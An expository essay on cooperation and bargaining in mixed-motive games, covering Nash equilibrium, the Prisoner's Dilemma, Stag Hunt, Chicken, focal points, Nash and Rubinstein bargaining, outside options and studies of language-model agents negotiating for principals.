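# Cooperation, conflict and bargaining in mixed-motive games, and AI agents that negotiate for different parties

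## Games where interests partly agree and partly conflict

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale but want different prices, and a union and an employer both want to avoid a strike but disagree over the wage. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with a 1944 book whose sharpest results concerned two players with directly opposed interests. John Nash extended the theory to other games in the early 1950s, and in 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling made the mixture of conflict and common interest his main subject. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), Schelling believed that almost every decision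 involving several people contains such a mixture.

### A sale with $40 to share

Suppose the owner of an item would sell it for no less than $60, and a buyer would pay up to $100. Each sends an agent, human or software, to negotiate. The person or organisation an agent represents is its principal. The $60 and the $100 are the principals' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept.

At a price of p dollars, the seller's principal gains p − 60 and the buyer's principal gains 100 − p. These gains add up to $40 at any price. This total gain from an agreement is called the surplus. If the talks fail, each principal keeps what they had and gains nothing. The gains in that case, (0, 0), are called the disagreement point.

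Any price between $60 and $100 is a Pareto improvement over no deal, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Raising the price from $75 to $80 is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer pays the seller $5 more.

Game theorists call the numbers they attach to outcomes payoffs. Strictly, payoffs measure utility, which is how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered. This example treats dollars as utility, which assumes that each principal cares only about its own money and values every dollar equally. Without this assumption, a perfectly rational player facing money payoffs might cooperate out of concern for the other player's income, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out.

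### Between pure conflict and pure coordination

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling placed games like this sale between two extremes. If we plot each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, the points in a game of pure conflict lie along a line that slopes down, because whatever one player gains the other loses, while in a game of pure coordination they lie along a line that slopes up. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by an upward slope and at least one pair joined by a downward slope. In the sale, going from no deal (0, 0) to a price of $80 (20, 20) helps both players, while going from $80 to $90 (30, 10) helps the seller and hurts the buyer.

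Schelling's illustration has Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, unable to communicate, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins by getting off at the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wins by getting off at a different one, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both need to meet but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another, the game is mixed-motive. Schelling chose the term to describe the relation between the players, who are both partners and adversaries, and not any confusion in either player about what he wants.

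### Nash equilibrium

The two agents could settle the sale in a single move. Each secretly writes down a claim on the $40, in whole dollars. If the claims add up to $40 or less, each principal gets what its agent claimed; otherwise, there is no sale.

The best claim for the seller's agent depends on what the buyer's agent claims. If the buyer's agent claims $25, the best reply is $15; if it claims $10, the best reply is $30. So the seller's agent has no dominant strategy, meaning one that does better than any alternative whatever the other side does. A weaker concept, the Nash equilibrium, does apply. It is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Claims of $15 by the seller's agent and $25 by the buyer's agent, which amount to a price of $75, form one. If the seller's agent asks for $16 instead, the sale falls through, and if it asks for $14, it gets a dollar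 less.

All 41 pairs of claims that add up to exactly $40 pass the same check, including those that give one side everything. So does a much worse pair, in which both agents claim the full $40 and no sale happens. Neither agent can gain by lowering its claim alone, because the sale would go through only if it claimed zero.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies. His proof links each combination of strategies to the combinations that are best replies to it, then uses a theorem from topology to show that some combination is a best reply to itself. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling’s Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for expecting people to play an equilibrium. If everybody believed a prediction that was not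 an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something else, and the prediction would be wrong. This argument rules out many predictions, but it does not help anyone choose among more than forty equilibria.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma: the temptation to defect

Suppose the agents have agreed on $80. The owner must now ship the item at the same time as the buyer sends the money, and no court can enforce the deal. If both perform, each gains $20. An owner who keeps the item and still receives the money gains $80, while one who ships and receives nothing loses $60. A buyer who receives the item without paying gains $100, while one who pays and receives nothing loses $80. Each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so two self-interested parties both withhold and gain nothing.

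This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The standard version has simpler numbers. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the four payoffs, from 5 down to 0, temptation, reward, punishment and sucker, and any numbers in that order produce the same dilemma. Some theorists also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs. Here the reward of 3 exceeds the average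 of 2.5, so two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the connection with trade using two people who each own a cap in the colour the other wants. Each prefers two caps to one, so each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both would gain from a swap. Any market has to solve or avoid this problem. More trust would not be enough, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does best by defecting.

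### The Stag Hunt: a lack of assurance

One way around the problem is an escrow service, a third party that holds the goods and the money until both have arrived. Suppose that joining costs each side $10 and that the service is useless unless both join. If both do, each nets $10. A party that joins alone loses its $10, and a party that stays out gets nothing. Neither side is now tempted to cheat, but each has to worry about whether the other will join.

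In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) takes the general form of this problem from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If q is the probability that the other hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth 4q on average against a safe 3, so it pays only when q is above three quarters. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either will go for the hare. (In the escrow case the threshold is one half.)

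Theorists disagree about whether to predict the better equilibrium. In a similar game where the choices are war and peace, Schelling thought peace was the most plausible outcome for rational players who had no doubts about each other, but that a little nervousness could destroy it. Myerson argues against ruling out the worse equilibrium. He imagines two islands where people play the same Stag Hunt every day, friendly on one and aggressive on the other. Someone on the aggressive island who acted friendly would only lower his own payoff, from 20 to 0. The general expectation has to change, and no individual can change it by example. Skyrms reports that in standard models where members of a population usually adopt the strategy with the highest payoff but occasionally make mistakes, nearly everyone hunts hare nearly all the time. He also cites experiments in which people hunted stag despite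 the risk, and takes this as a sign that the models leave something out.

### Chicken: a contest over who yields

In the third game, the difficulty arises before the agents have agreed on a price. Each agent either insists on a price that favors its own side or yields. If both yield, the price is $80. If only the seller's agent insists, the price is $90, and if only the buyer's agent insists, it is $70. If both insist, there is no sale.

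| | Buyer's agent yields | Buyer's agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent yields** | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| **Seller's agent insists** | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, each agent does best to insist if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will insist. The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises, and each agent prefers the one where the other yields. An agent that could visibly bind itself to insist would get the outcome it prefers, which is why Schelling gave commitment so much attention.

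There is also an equilibrium in which each agent insists with probability one half. Insisting then earns $30 half the time and nothing otherwise, while yielding earns $10 or $20 with equal probability. Both choices average $15, so neither agent has a reason to change. But one time in four both insist, the sale fails, and they lose the whole $40. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences applies the same calculation to two countries deciding whether to mobilise over a disputed territory, and concludes that the risk of war depends on what the loser gets as well as on what the winner gets. Likewise, if the side that yields in the sale kept $15 and the side that insisted took $25, each agent would insist only a quarter of the time, and the sale would fail one time in sixteen.

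If pride, for example, made both sides prefer no sale to yielding while the other insists, a game of Chicken over a sale would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, because insisting would be each side's best choice whatever the other did.

### Focal points

Schelling argued that when there are many equilibria, people settle on one by looking for something conspicuous in the situation that each expects the other to notice too. He called this a focal point. He tried the idea on small groups, which he admitted were an unscientific sample. He asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if no place or time had been set. An absolute majority picked Grand Central Station, and almost everyone picked noon. He also asked 40 people to claim shares of $100 under the rule used above for the $40, and 36 of them claimed $50.

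The conspicuous division can be an unequal one. Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. The problem is arithmetically similar to dividing the $100, but most people settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most answers went back to an even split. A focal point can also be unfair. Schelling remarked that splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom is as mathematically neat as splitting the $100.

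Schelling believed that focal points also guide bargainers who can talk, citing the pull of round numbers, precedents and a mediator's suggestion. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) set out one argument for this in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. At the deadline no further reply is possible, so the parties are in effect back to guessing what the other will do, and whatever outcome would be obvious then also carries weight earlier in the bargaining.

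Experiments with real money have given mixed support to Thomas Schelling's idea that people can coordinate by choosing the option that stands out. Isoni and colleagues describe a study by Vincent Crawford and colleagues in which two players won money if they chose the same one of two options, one of which was labelled X. When every payoff was $5, 76% of players chose X, enough for two players picked at random to match 64% of the time. When each option paid $5.10 to a different player and $5 to the other, matching fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

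Equal division has held up better. In an experiment by Judith Mehta and colleagues, pairs divided £10 that they could earn only by pooling four aces. When each player held two aces, 95% claimed £5. When one held three and the other held one, about half still claimed £5, and only 12% of those with three aces asked for £7.50. Some people may simply like equal shares, so this is weaker support for Schelling than it seems. What the players know also matters. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had people bargain over their chances of winning prizes of different sizes. Those who knew only their own prize tended to split the chances evenly, while those who knew both prizes often equalised expected winnings. In the sale, $80 stands out as the midpoint only to agents who know both reservation prices.

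### Binding agreements, principals and agents

Withholding saves the owner an item worth $60 and saves the buyer $80, whatever the other side does. If a court were certain to impose a penalty of more than $80 for withholding, performing would be the dominant strategy for both, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Game theorists call a game cooperative if agreements are enforceable and non-cooperative if they are not, so the terms refer to enforcement, not goodwill. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash assumed that the parties could discuss their situation and agree on an enforceable joint plan. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he had proposed studying cooperative games by treating the offers and replies of a negotiation as moves in a larger non-cooperative game and finding that game's equilibria. This approach is useful because a court can hold the parties to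 $80 once they have agreed on it, but the game of Chicken over the price takes place before there is any contract to enforce.

In the sale, the agents make the choices but the principals receive the payoffs, and an agent may have interests of its own. An agent paid a flat fee per completed sale has no reason to hold out for $90 when offered $61, and would accept $55 if the owner had not forbidden it. Limits on an agent can also help its principal against the other side. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions that a firm's owners may profit from sending a manager with limited powers to negotiate. AI agents already buy and sell for people, as in the AI company Anthropic's Project Deal, and those people bear the results of the bargains.

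## How two parties divide a gain

When two agents each claimed part of the $40 surplus from the sale, all 41 pairs of claims that added up to $40 were equilibria, including those that left one side with nothing. Economists had long attributed the choice among such outcomes to bargaining ability, which they did not model. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two equally skilled parties should expect. He assumed that each was highly rational, could accurately compare its own desires for different things, and knew the other's preferences.

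### Nash's bargaining problem

A bargaining problem in Nash's sense consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities the two parties can reach by agreeing. A solution is a rule that picks one point from the feasible set of each problem.

Suppose A and B can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. A's utility is the number of dollars A receives. B's utility is the square root of the number of dollars B receives, so $100 is worth 10 to B and $25 is worth 5. These utilities represent how each party chooses between gambles. B is indifferent between a certain $25 and a coin toss for $100, because half of 10 is 5. B is more averse to risk than A, who would want $50 to give up the same coin toss.

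If A gets x dollars, the two utilities are x and √(100 − x). On a graph, these pairs of utilities form a curve from (0, 10) to (100, 0), and the feasible set is the area between the curve and the axes. Nash required the set to be convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) because the parties can always agree to choose between two agreements at random.

Nash then set conditions, or axioms, for a solution. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, list four:

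- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle on a point if the feasible set contains a Pareto improvement on it.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement. The units of utility are arbitrary, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
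- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would pick a certain point from a large set, they pick the same point from any smaller set that still contains it.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and it selects the point where the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point is largest. In the example, the product is x × √(100 − x). It is about 354 for an even split and about 358 if A gets $80. The maximum, about 385, comes at x = 66.67, so A gets two thirds of the money.

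B does worse because B is less willing to risk a breakdown. At an even split, one more dollar would raise A's utility by 2% and B's by only about 1%, so A would accept about twice as large a risk of losing the deal to get that dollar. At $66.67 for A and $33.33 for B, an extra dollar would raise each party's utility by about 1.5%, so both would accept about the same risk to get it.

The example also shows why the axioms lead to this rule. Scale invariance lets us measure A's utility in units of 66.67 and B's in units of 5.77, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point then has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest, and reach a product above 1. This is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product.

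All points with non-negative utilities that add up to 2 or less form a triangle. The triangle is symmetric between the two parties, so its solution must be (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. The real feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so (1, 1) is also its solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the original units, A gets $66.67.

### Two rival rules

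In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) reached a different answer from a different set of four axioms. Each party's maximum is the most it could get without making the other worse off than under disagreement, which here is 100 for A and 10 for B. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible. Setting x/100 equal to √(100 − x)/10 gives a fraction of 0.618, so A gets $61.80.

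The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain in utility. Setting x equal to √(100 − x) gives A only $9.51.

| Rule | A's dollars | B's dollars | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 66.67 | 33.33 | 66.67 | 5.77 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.80 | 38.20 | 61.80 | 6.18 |
| Egalitarian | 9.51 | 90.49 | 9.51 | 9.51 |

The egalitarian figure depends on the units used to measure each party's utility. If we multiply B's utility by ten, B's choices between gambles stay the same, but the egalitarian rule now gives A $61.80. This matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky figure because both parties' utilities now run from 0 to 100. The other two rules divide the money as before. The egalitarian rule therefore requires a way to compare A's gain with B's, which the theory of choice between gambles does not provide.

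The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but only Nash's rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a regulation forbids A from taking more than $80, which is more than either rule had given A. The cap doesn't change the division under Nash's rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it reduces A's share from $61.80 to $54.16, because that rule depends on the most A could get, which has fallen from $100 to $80.

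Nash defended his axiom by arguing that if two rational people would consider a bargain fair when they had more options, they should be willing to agree not to pursue the other options. The opposing view is that a party's claim depends partly on what it could have hoped for, even if nobody expected it to get that much.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with monotonicity. This axiom says, roughly, that a party should not end up worse off when new options raise the most it can get at every level of the other party's utility, without changing the other party's maximum. Nash's rule can violate this. If the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), Nash's rule picks (75, 75). If (100, 70) then replaces the corner at (75, 75), the second party can get at least as much as before at every level of the first party's utility, but Nash's rule picks (100, 70),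 so the second party's utility falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would raise both parties from 75 to about 76.9.

Roth and Malouf describe an experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen that bears on the dispute. Ten pairs of students divided a dollar, and ten more pairs did the same with one player's share capped at 60 cents. All twenty pairs split the dollar evenly. If money is treated as utility, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts 37.5 cents for the capped player. The result favours Nash's axiom, but the test was mild because the cap still allowed an even split, the most conspicuous division.

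### Taking turns to make offers

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models the negotiation itself, which Nash's axioms leave out. Party 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1. Party 2 can accept, which ends the game, or reject and make its own proposal in the next round. The parties can keep alternating indefinitely. In the best-known version, each round of delay multiplies the value of party 1's share by δ1 and party 2's by δ2. If δ1 is 0.9, party 1 values a dollar received in the next round at 90 cents now.

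Nash equilibrium alone does little to narrow down how the parties will divide the pie. Party 2 could plan to refuse anything below 90% of the pie, and party 1's best reply to that plan would be to offer 90%. But if party 1 offered 50% anyway, party 2 would do better to take it than to wait for 90% of a pie that had lost half its value, or for a concession that might never come. Rubinstein therefore required each party's plan to be its best choice from every point in the negotiation onwards, including points the parties never reach. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium.

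Let x be the share party 1 keeps when it makes the proposal, and y the share party 2 keeps when it does. By rejecting, party 2 can get y one round later, which is worth δ2y now. Party 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = δ2y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

With δ1 = 0.9 and δ2 = 0.8, x is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.714. Out of $100, party 1 proposes $71.43 for itself and $28.57 for party 2, who accepts at once. If party 2 refused, it could keep $35.71 in the next round, which is worth 80% of that now, or $28.57.

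This calculation finds one equilibrium but does not rule out others. Rasmusen (2001) credits Avner Shaked and John Sutton with an easier proof than Rubinstein's that no others exist. Let M be the most that party 1 could keep as proposer in any subgame perfect equilibrium. In the next round, party 2 never needs to offer party 1 more than δ1M, so it can secure at least 1 − δ1M for itself. Party 1 must therefore give up at least δ2(1 − δ1M) in the current round, so M cannot exceed the x in the formula. A parallel argument shows that the least party 1 could keep is not below x, so party 1 keeps exactly x as proposer in every such equilibrium.

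A more patient party gets a larger share because the other side has to match what the patient party could get by waiting. If the two discount factors were swapped, party 1's share as first proposer would fall from 71.4% to 35.7%. Going first also helps, but less in this example, since party 1 would still get 64.3% if party 2 made the first offer. If δ2 is zero and party 1 goes first, party 1 takes everything because party 2 gains nothing by waiting. This is also the textbook prediction for the ultimatum game, in which one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

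The split also depends on how waiting reduces each party's payoff. Rubinstein considered a version in which each party loses a fixed amount per round. If party 1 loses even slightly less per round than party 2, party 1 gets the whole pie when it goes first. A small difference in patience can thus lead to a moderate advantage or a total one, depending on an assumption that would be hard to check in a real negotiation.

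In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) looked for these effects in Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google language model. Two copies bargained over an item, with the seller making the first offer and each side knowing the other's reservation price. When the researchers varied the seller's cost, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's formula implies for fixed levels of patience. The seller also benefited from going first. When the researchers told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, the prices changed and the discount factors inferred from them fell.

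This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. The prompts contained no discount factors, and the researchers inferred the agents' patience from the same prices that the theory was meant to explain. An agent told to accept a slightly worse price may also be following instructions without reasoning about the value of waiting.

### From rapid offers to Nash's solution

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected the two approaches. It studied two models, one in which the parties want to settle because they are impatient and another in which they do so because the talks might break down. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle in any single round becomes negligible.

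To apply the breakdown model to A and B's $100, suppose that neither is impatient, but that after each rejection there is a 10% chance that the talks end and both get nothing. When B proposes, B must offer A 90% of what A would receive as proposer in the next round. When A proposes, A must offer B enough to give B 90% of the utility B would get as proposer in the next round. Solving the two equations gives A $70.11 if A proposes first and $63.10 if B does. If the chance of breakdown is only 1%, the figures are $67.00 and $66.33. As the chance approaches zero, both figures approach $66.67, which is A's share in the division that maximises the product of the two parties' utilities.

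This gives some support to independence of irrelevant alternatives. A cap of $80 on A's share would change none of these figures, because neither party would propose giving A that much in equilibrium. The calculation uses nothing from the feasible set except the two proposals and what each party gets if the talks collapse.

In the model with impatience, the advantage of going first shrinks as offers become more frequent, but the advantage of patience remains. Suppose the factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a one-day delay. With one offer a day, party 1 gets 71.4% if it opens and 64.3% if party 2 does. With ten offers a day, the figures are 68.3% and 67.6%. As the time between offers approaches zero, party 1's share approaches 67.9% whoever opens. Under Nash's original rule, two parties who both value money linearly would split evenly, so this limit is a Nash solution only if the chosen utilities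 also reflect patience.

Binmore and colleagues make this a condition of their result: the utilities have to reflect the reason for settling, and the disagreement point has to suit the situation. In the breakdown model, the disagreement point is what the parties get if the talks end. In the model with impatience, it is what they get while they are still disagreeing. Someone who applies Nash's formula to a wage negotiation, for example, first has to decide whether the workers' alternative is another job or the strike pay they receive in the meantime. (In 1953 Nash extended his theory to parties who choose threats that determine the disagreement point.)

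### How people divide money and lottery tickets

Under both Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the agreement depends only on the players' utilities. In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) had pairs of people bargain over how to divide lottery tickets for cash prizes, to avoid having to guess how much their subjects disliked risk. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their own prize and otherwise got nothing. Because there were only two possible results for each player, we can set the utility of winning at 1 and of losing at 0. A 40% chance then has a utility of 0.4, whatever the player's attitude to risk.

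In one game both prizes were $1, and in another they were $1.25 and $3.75. The two games are identical in terms of utility, so both rules predict that the players will share the tickets equally in each. Eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize came close to this, with an average gap of 2.5 percentage points in the game with unequal prizes. Among eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67% of the tickets on average, less than the 75% needed to equalise expected winnings.

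The less informed pairs may have been bargaining as Nash predicted, or they may have been splitting the tickets equally because tickets were all that both players could see. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment separated these possibilities by using chips worth cash. In some games, the pair could share out 100 chips in any way. In others, one player could get up to 150 chips or the other up to 75, so each chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. If utility rises in line with money over such small sums, scale invariance predicts 75 chips for the first player and 37.5 for the second. Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly took 50 each.

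When the players did know both values, and one earned one cent per chip and the other three, the agreements moved towards equal earnings. Of the 41 agreements that wasted none of the available gain, 37 lay between an equal division of the chips and an equal division of the money. Nydegger and Owen had found a stronger effect in face-to-face bargaining. Their students divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each earned 40 cents. Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each if money is treated as utility.

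Scale invariance therefore doesn't describe how these people bargained. They tended to equalise something both could observe, which depended on what the experimenters had told them. But few insisted on equality when it was wasteful. In a further game, one player could receive at most 60% of the lottery tickets and the other at most 30%, and both could receive their maximum at once. A strictly egalitarian rule would stop at 30% each. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each. These experiments involved students and small sums, so we can't tell from them whether firms negotiating over millions would be as drawn to equal division.

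### Trading across issues

Many negotiations cover several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, which lets the parties enlarge the surplus by trading concessions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a simple test of whether AI agents can find such trades. Two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. The first agent values a unit of the first good at 2 and a unit of the second at 1, and the second agent's values are the reverse.

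| Division | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split each good equally | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Each takes all of its preferred good | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| First agent also takes 25 units of the second good | 225 | 150 | 375 |

Splitting everything equally wastes a quarter of the possible total, although it looks fair. Finding the trade does not end the conflict. As the last row shows, the first agent could also demand 25 units of the second good, and the second agent would still be no worse off than under the equal split. Any change to this division that helped one agent would hurt the other, even though the total is below 400. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both choose 200 each because the problem is symmetric.

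Nash's own example was a barter between two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine items between them and have no money. His rule has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up as a clumsy substitute for a cash payment. If he kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56.

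If the numbers were dollars and Bill had cash, each item could go to whoever valued it more, for a total gain of $18. Nash showed that when both parties value money linearly, his rule maximises the total gain and splits it equally. Bill would take the pen, the toy and the knife, hand over the book and pay Jack $9, leaving each of them $9 better off.

Differences in what people want also seem to make agreement easier in practice. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) reports that human negotiators reached agreement more often when the two sides valued the items differently than when they valued them similarly. They also more often found an envy-free division, meaning that neither side would rather have had the other's share.

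### Language models dividing items

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, studied how language models divide a set of items that each side values differently. They compared nine language model variants with an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and with agents that followed simple fixed strategies. They then analysed what they call a meta-game, in which each player's move is to choose an agent to send, and looked for its Nash equilibria. The payoffs are estimates of how each agent does against each of the others. They used this method rather than simply ranking the agents by average score because an agent that does well against opponents that concede easily may do badly against itself.

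In the game of Chicken over the $40 surplus, for example, two principals who both send yielding agents get $20 each, but either could get $30 by sending an insisting agent. Game theorists call the missed $10 "regret". A pair of yielding agents would look best in a test of cooperation, even though a principal who sent one could be exploited.

Smithline and colleagues judged the agents in equilibrium by their regret, the total value they created and whether the divisions were envy-free. They repeatedly resampled their data to see how uncertain the estimates were. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance between total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Gradually adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes, so some of the failures came from the models'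 instructions. These models are now old, and the ranking of companies is probably out of date. The test against a rigid opponent should stay useful for longer, because a model that divides items sensibly with a copy of itself may still give too much away to an agent that never compromises.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compares more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, and one of its tasks is dividing items. Giving a model more computing time to reason did not reliably improve its results, but more capable models produced larger joint gains and also took more from weaker opponents. A principal facing a stronger agent can therefore end up with less even though the surplus has grown. For example, if the surplus rises from $40 to $50 and the stronger side's share rises from half to 70%, the weaker side's gain falls from $20 to $15.

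## Outside options, threats and commitments

So far, both parties have taken the consequences of failing to agree as fixed, but negotiators often try to change them. A seller may look for another buyer, a company may threaten to harm a competitor, and a union may prevent its own officials from giving way. These are forms of leverage, meaning anything that gets a party better terms by making disagreement worse for the other side or better for itself.

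### A rival buyer

Suppose that in the sale, where the seller's reservation price is $60 and the buyer's is $100, a rival buyer makes a firm offer of $70. The seller would gain $10 by accepting it. There are two ways to work out how the offer affects the price, and they give different answers.

One approach is to use the rival's offer as the disagreement point in Nash's rule. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (10, 0), which leaves $30 for the seller and the first buyer to share. An equal split gives the seller $15 on top of the original $10, or $25 in all, so the price rises from $80 to $85.

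The other is to treat the offer as an outside option, which a party can take only by leaving the negotiation. Without a rival, two equally patient parties who exchange offers rapidly would settle at about $80. The seller can threaten to leave and take the rival's $70, but doing so would cost the seller $10, so the buyer can ignore the threat and the price stays at $80. If the rival offered $90, the seller would leave unless the first buyer matched the offer.

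| Rival's offer | Price if it is the disagreement point | Price if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $80 |
| $70 | $85 | $80 |
| $79 | $89.50 | $80 |
| $90 | $95 | $90 |

An outside option improves a party's terms only if it is better than what the party would get without it. Muthoo (2000) calls this the outside option principle in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. For example, an employee who earns £65,001 gains nothing by showing the employer a job offer of £65,000.

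The principle follows from Rubinstein's model if each side can leave only after refusing an offer, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.95 and the buyer makes the first offer. Without a rival, the buyer offers the seller 0.95/1.95 of the $40 surplus, or $19.49, which is worth as much to the seller as refusing and making a counter-offer. A seller who can get $10 elsewhere still prefers the counter-offer to leaving, so the buyer's offer does not change. In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this prediction against the practice of using outside options as the disagreement point, and the outside option principle performed well in comparison.

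The disagreement point should still reflect what a party gets while the talks continue, or if chance ends them, as in the two models of rapid offers. Muthoo calls a payoff during the talks, such as the pleasure of living in an unsold house, an inside option. In his example of a chance breakdown, a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, but the housing market might pick up at any moment and end their chance of a deal. The seller would then gain £3,000 from another sale and the buyer £7,000 from another purchase. That leaves £10,000 of the £20,000 surplus to bargain over, and splitting it equally gives a price of £58,000 instead of £60,000.

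The effect of the rival's $70 offer on the price therefore depends on how the talks might end. If the seller alone decides when to leave, the price stays at $80. If the main reason to settle is a small risk that the first buyer's funding will fall through and leave the seller with only the rival, the price approaches $85.

Muthoo also applies the distinction to marriage, where divorce is the outside option and staying married without cooperating is the inside option. As long as divorce is unattractive to both spouses, the one who suffers less from fighting gets better terms. If divorce becomes attractive enough to one spouse, that spouse's outside option determines the terms instead.

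Avner Shaked found that the principle can fail if a party can leave immediately after the other side refuses its offer, as in quick telephone trades. A trader can then present an offer as final. The other side believes this in only some equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts a single price. The rival buyer may also negotiate instead of making a fixed offer. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If one buyer would pay up to $100 and the other up to $70, the principle predicts a price of $80, but the model has subgame perfect equilibria with every price from $80 to $100. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by adding restrictions, including that the seller never approaches a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail.

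### Threats that change the disagreement point

Muthoo uses the outside option principle to analyse a bribe. A corrupt police officer catches a thief with $1 million. If the officer reports the theft, the thief loses the money and suffers a penalty, and the officer gets nothing. They settle on a bribe of $500,000 no matter how severe the penalty is, because the officer would rather take half the money than report the thief.

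The penalty would matter if the officer could make the report automatic unless the thief paid. Suppose the thief would give up $1 million to avoid the penalty. The disagreement point would then be a loss of $1 million for the thief and zero for the officer, and splitting the gains from agreement equally would give the officer the whole $1 million.

In Nash's 1953 variable-threat game, each party first chooses a threat, which the rules require it to carry out if they fail to agree. The parties then bargain, with the result of carrying out both threats as the disagreement point.

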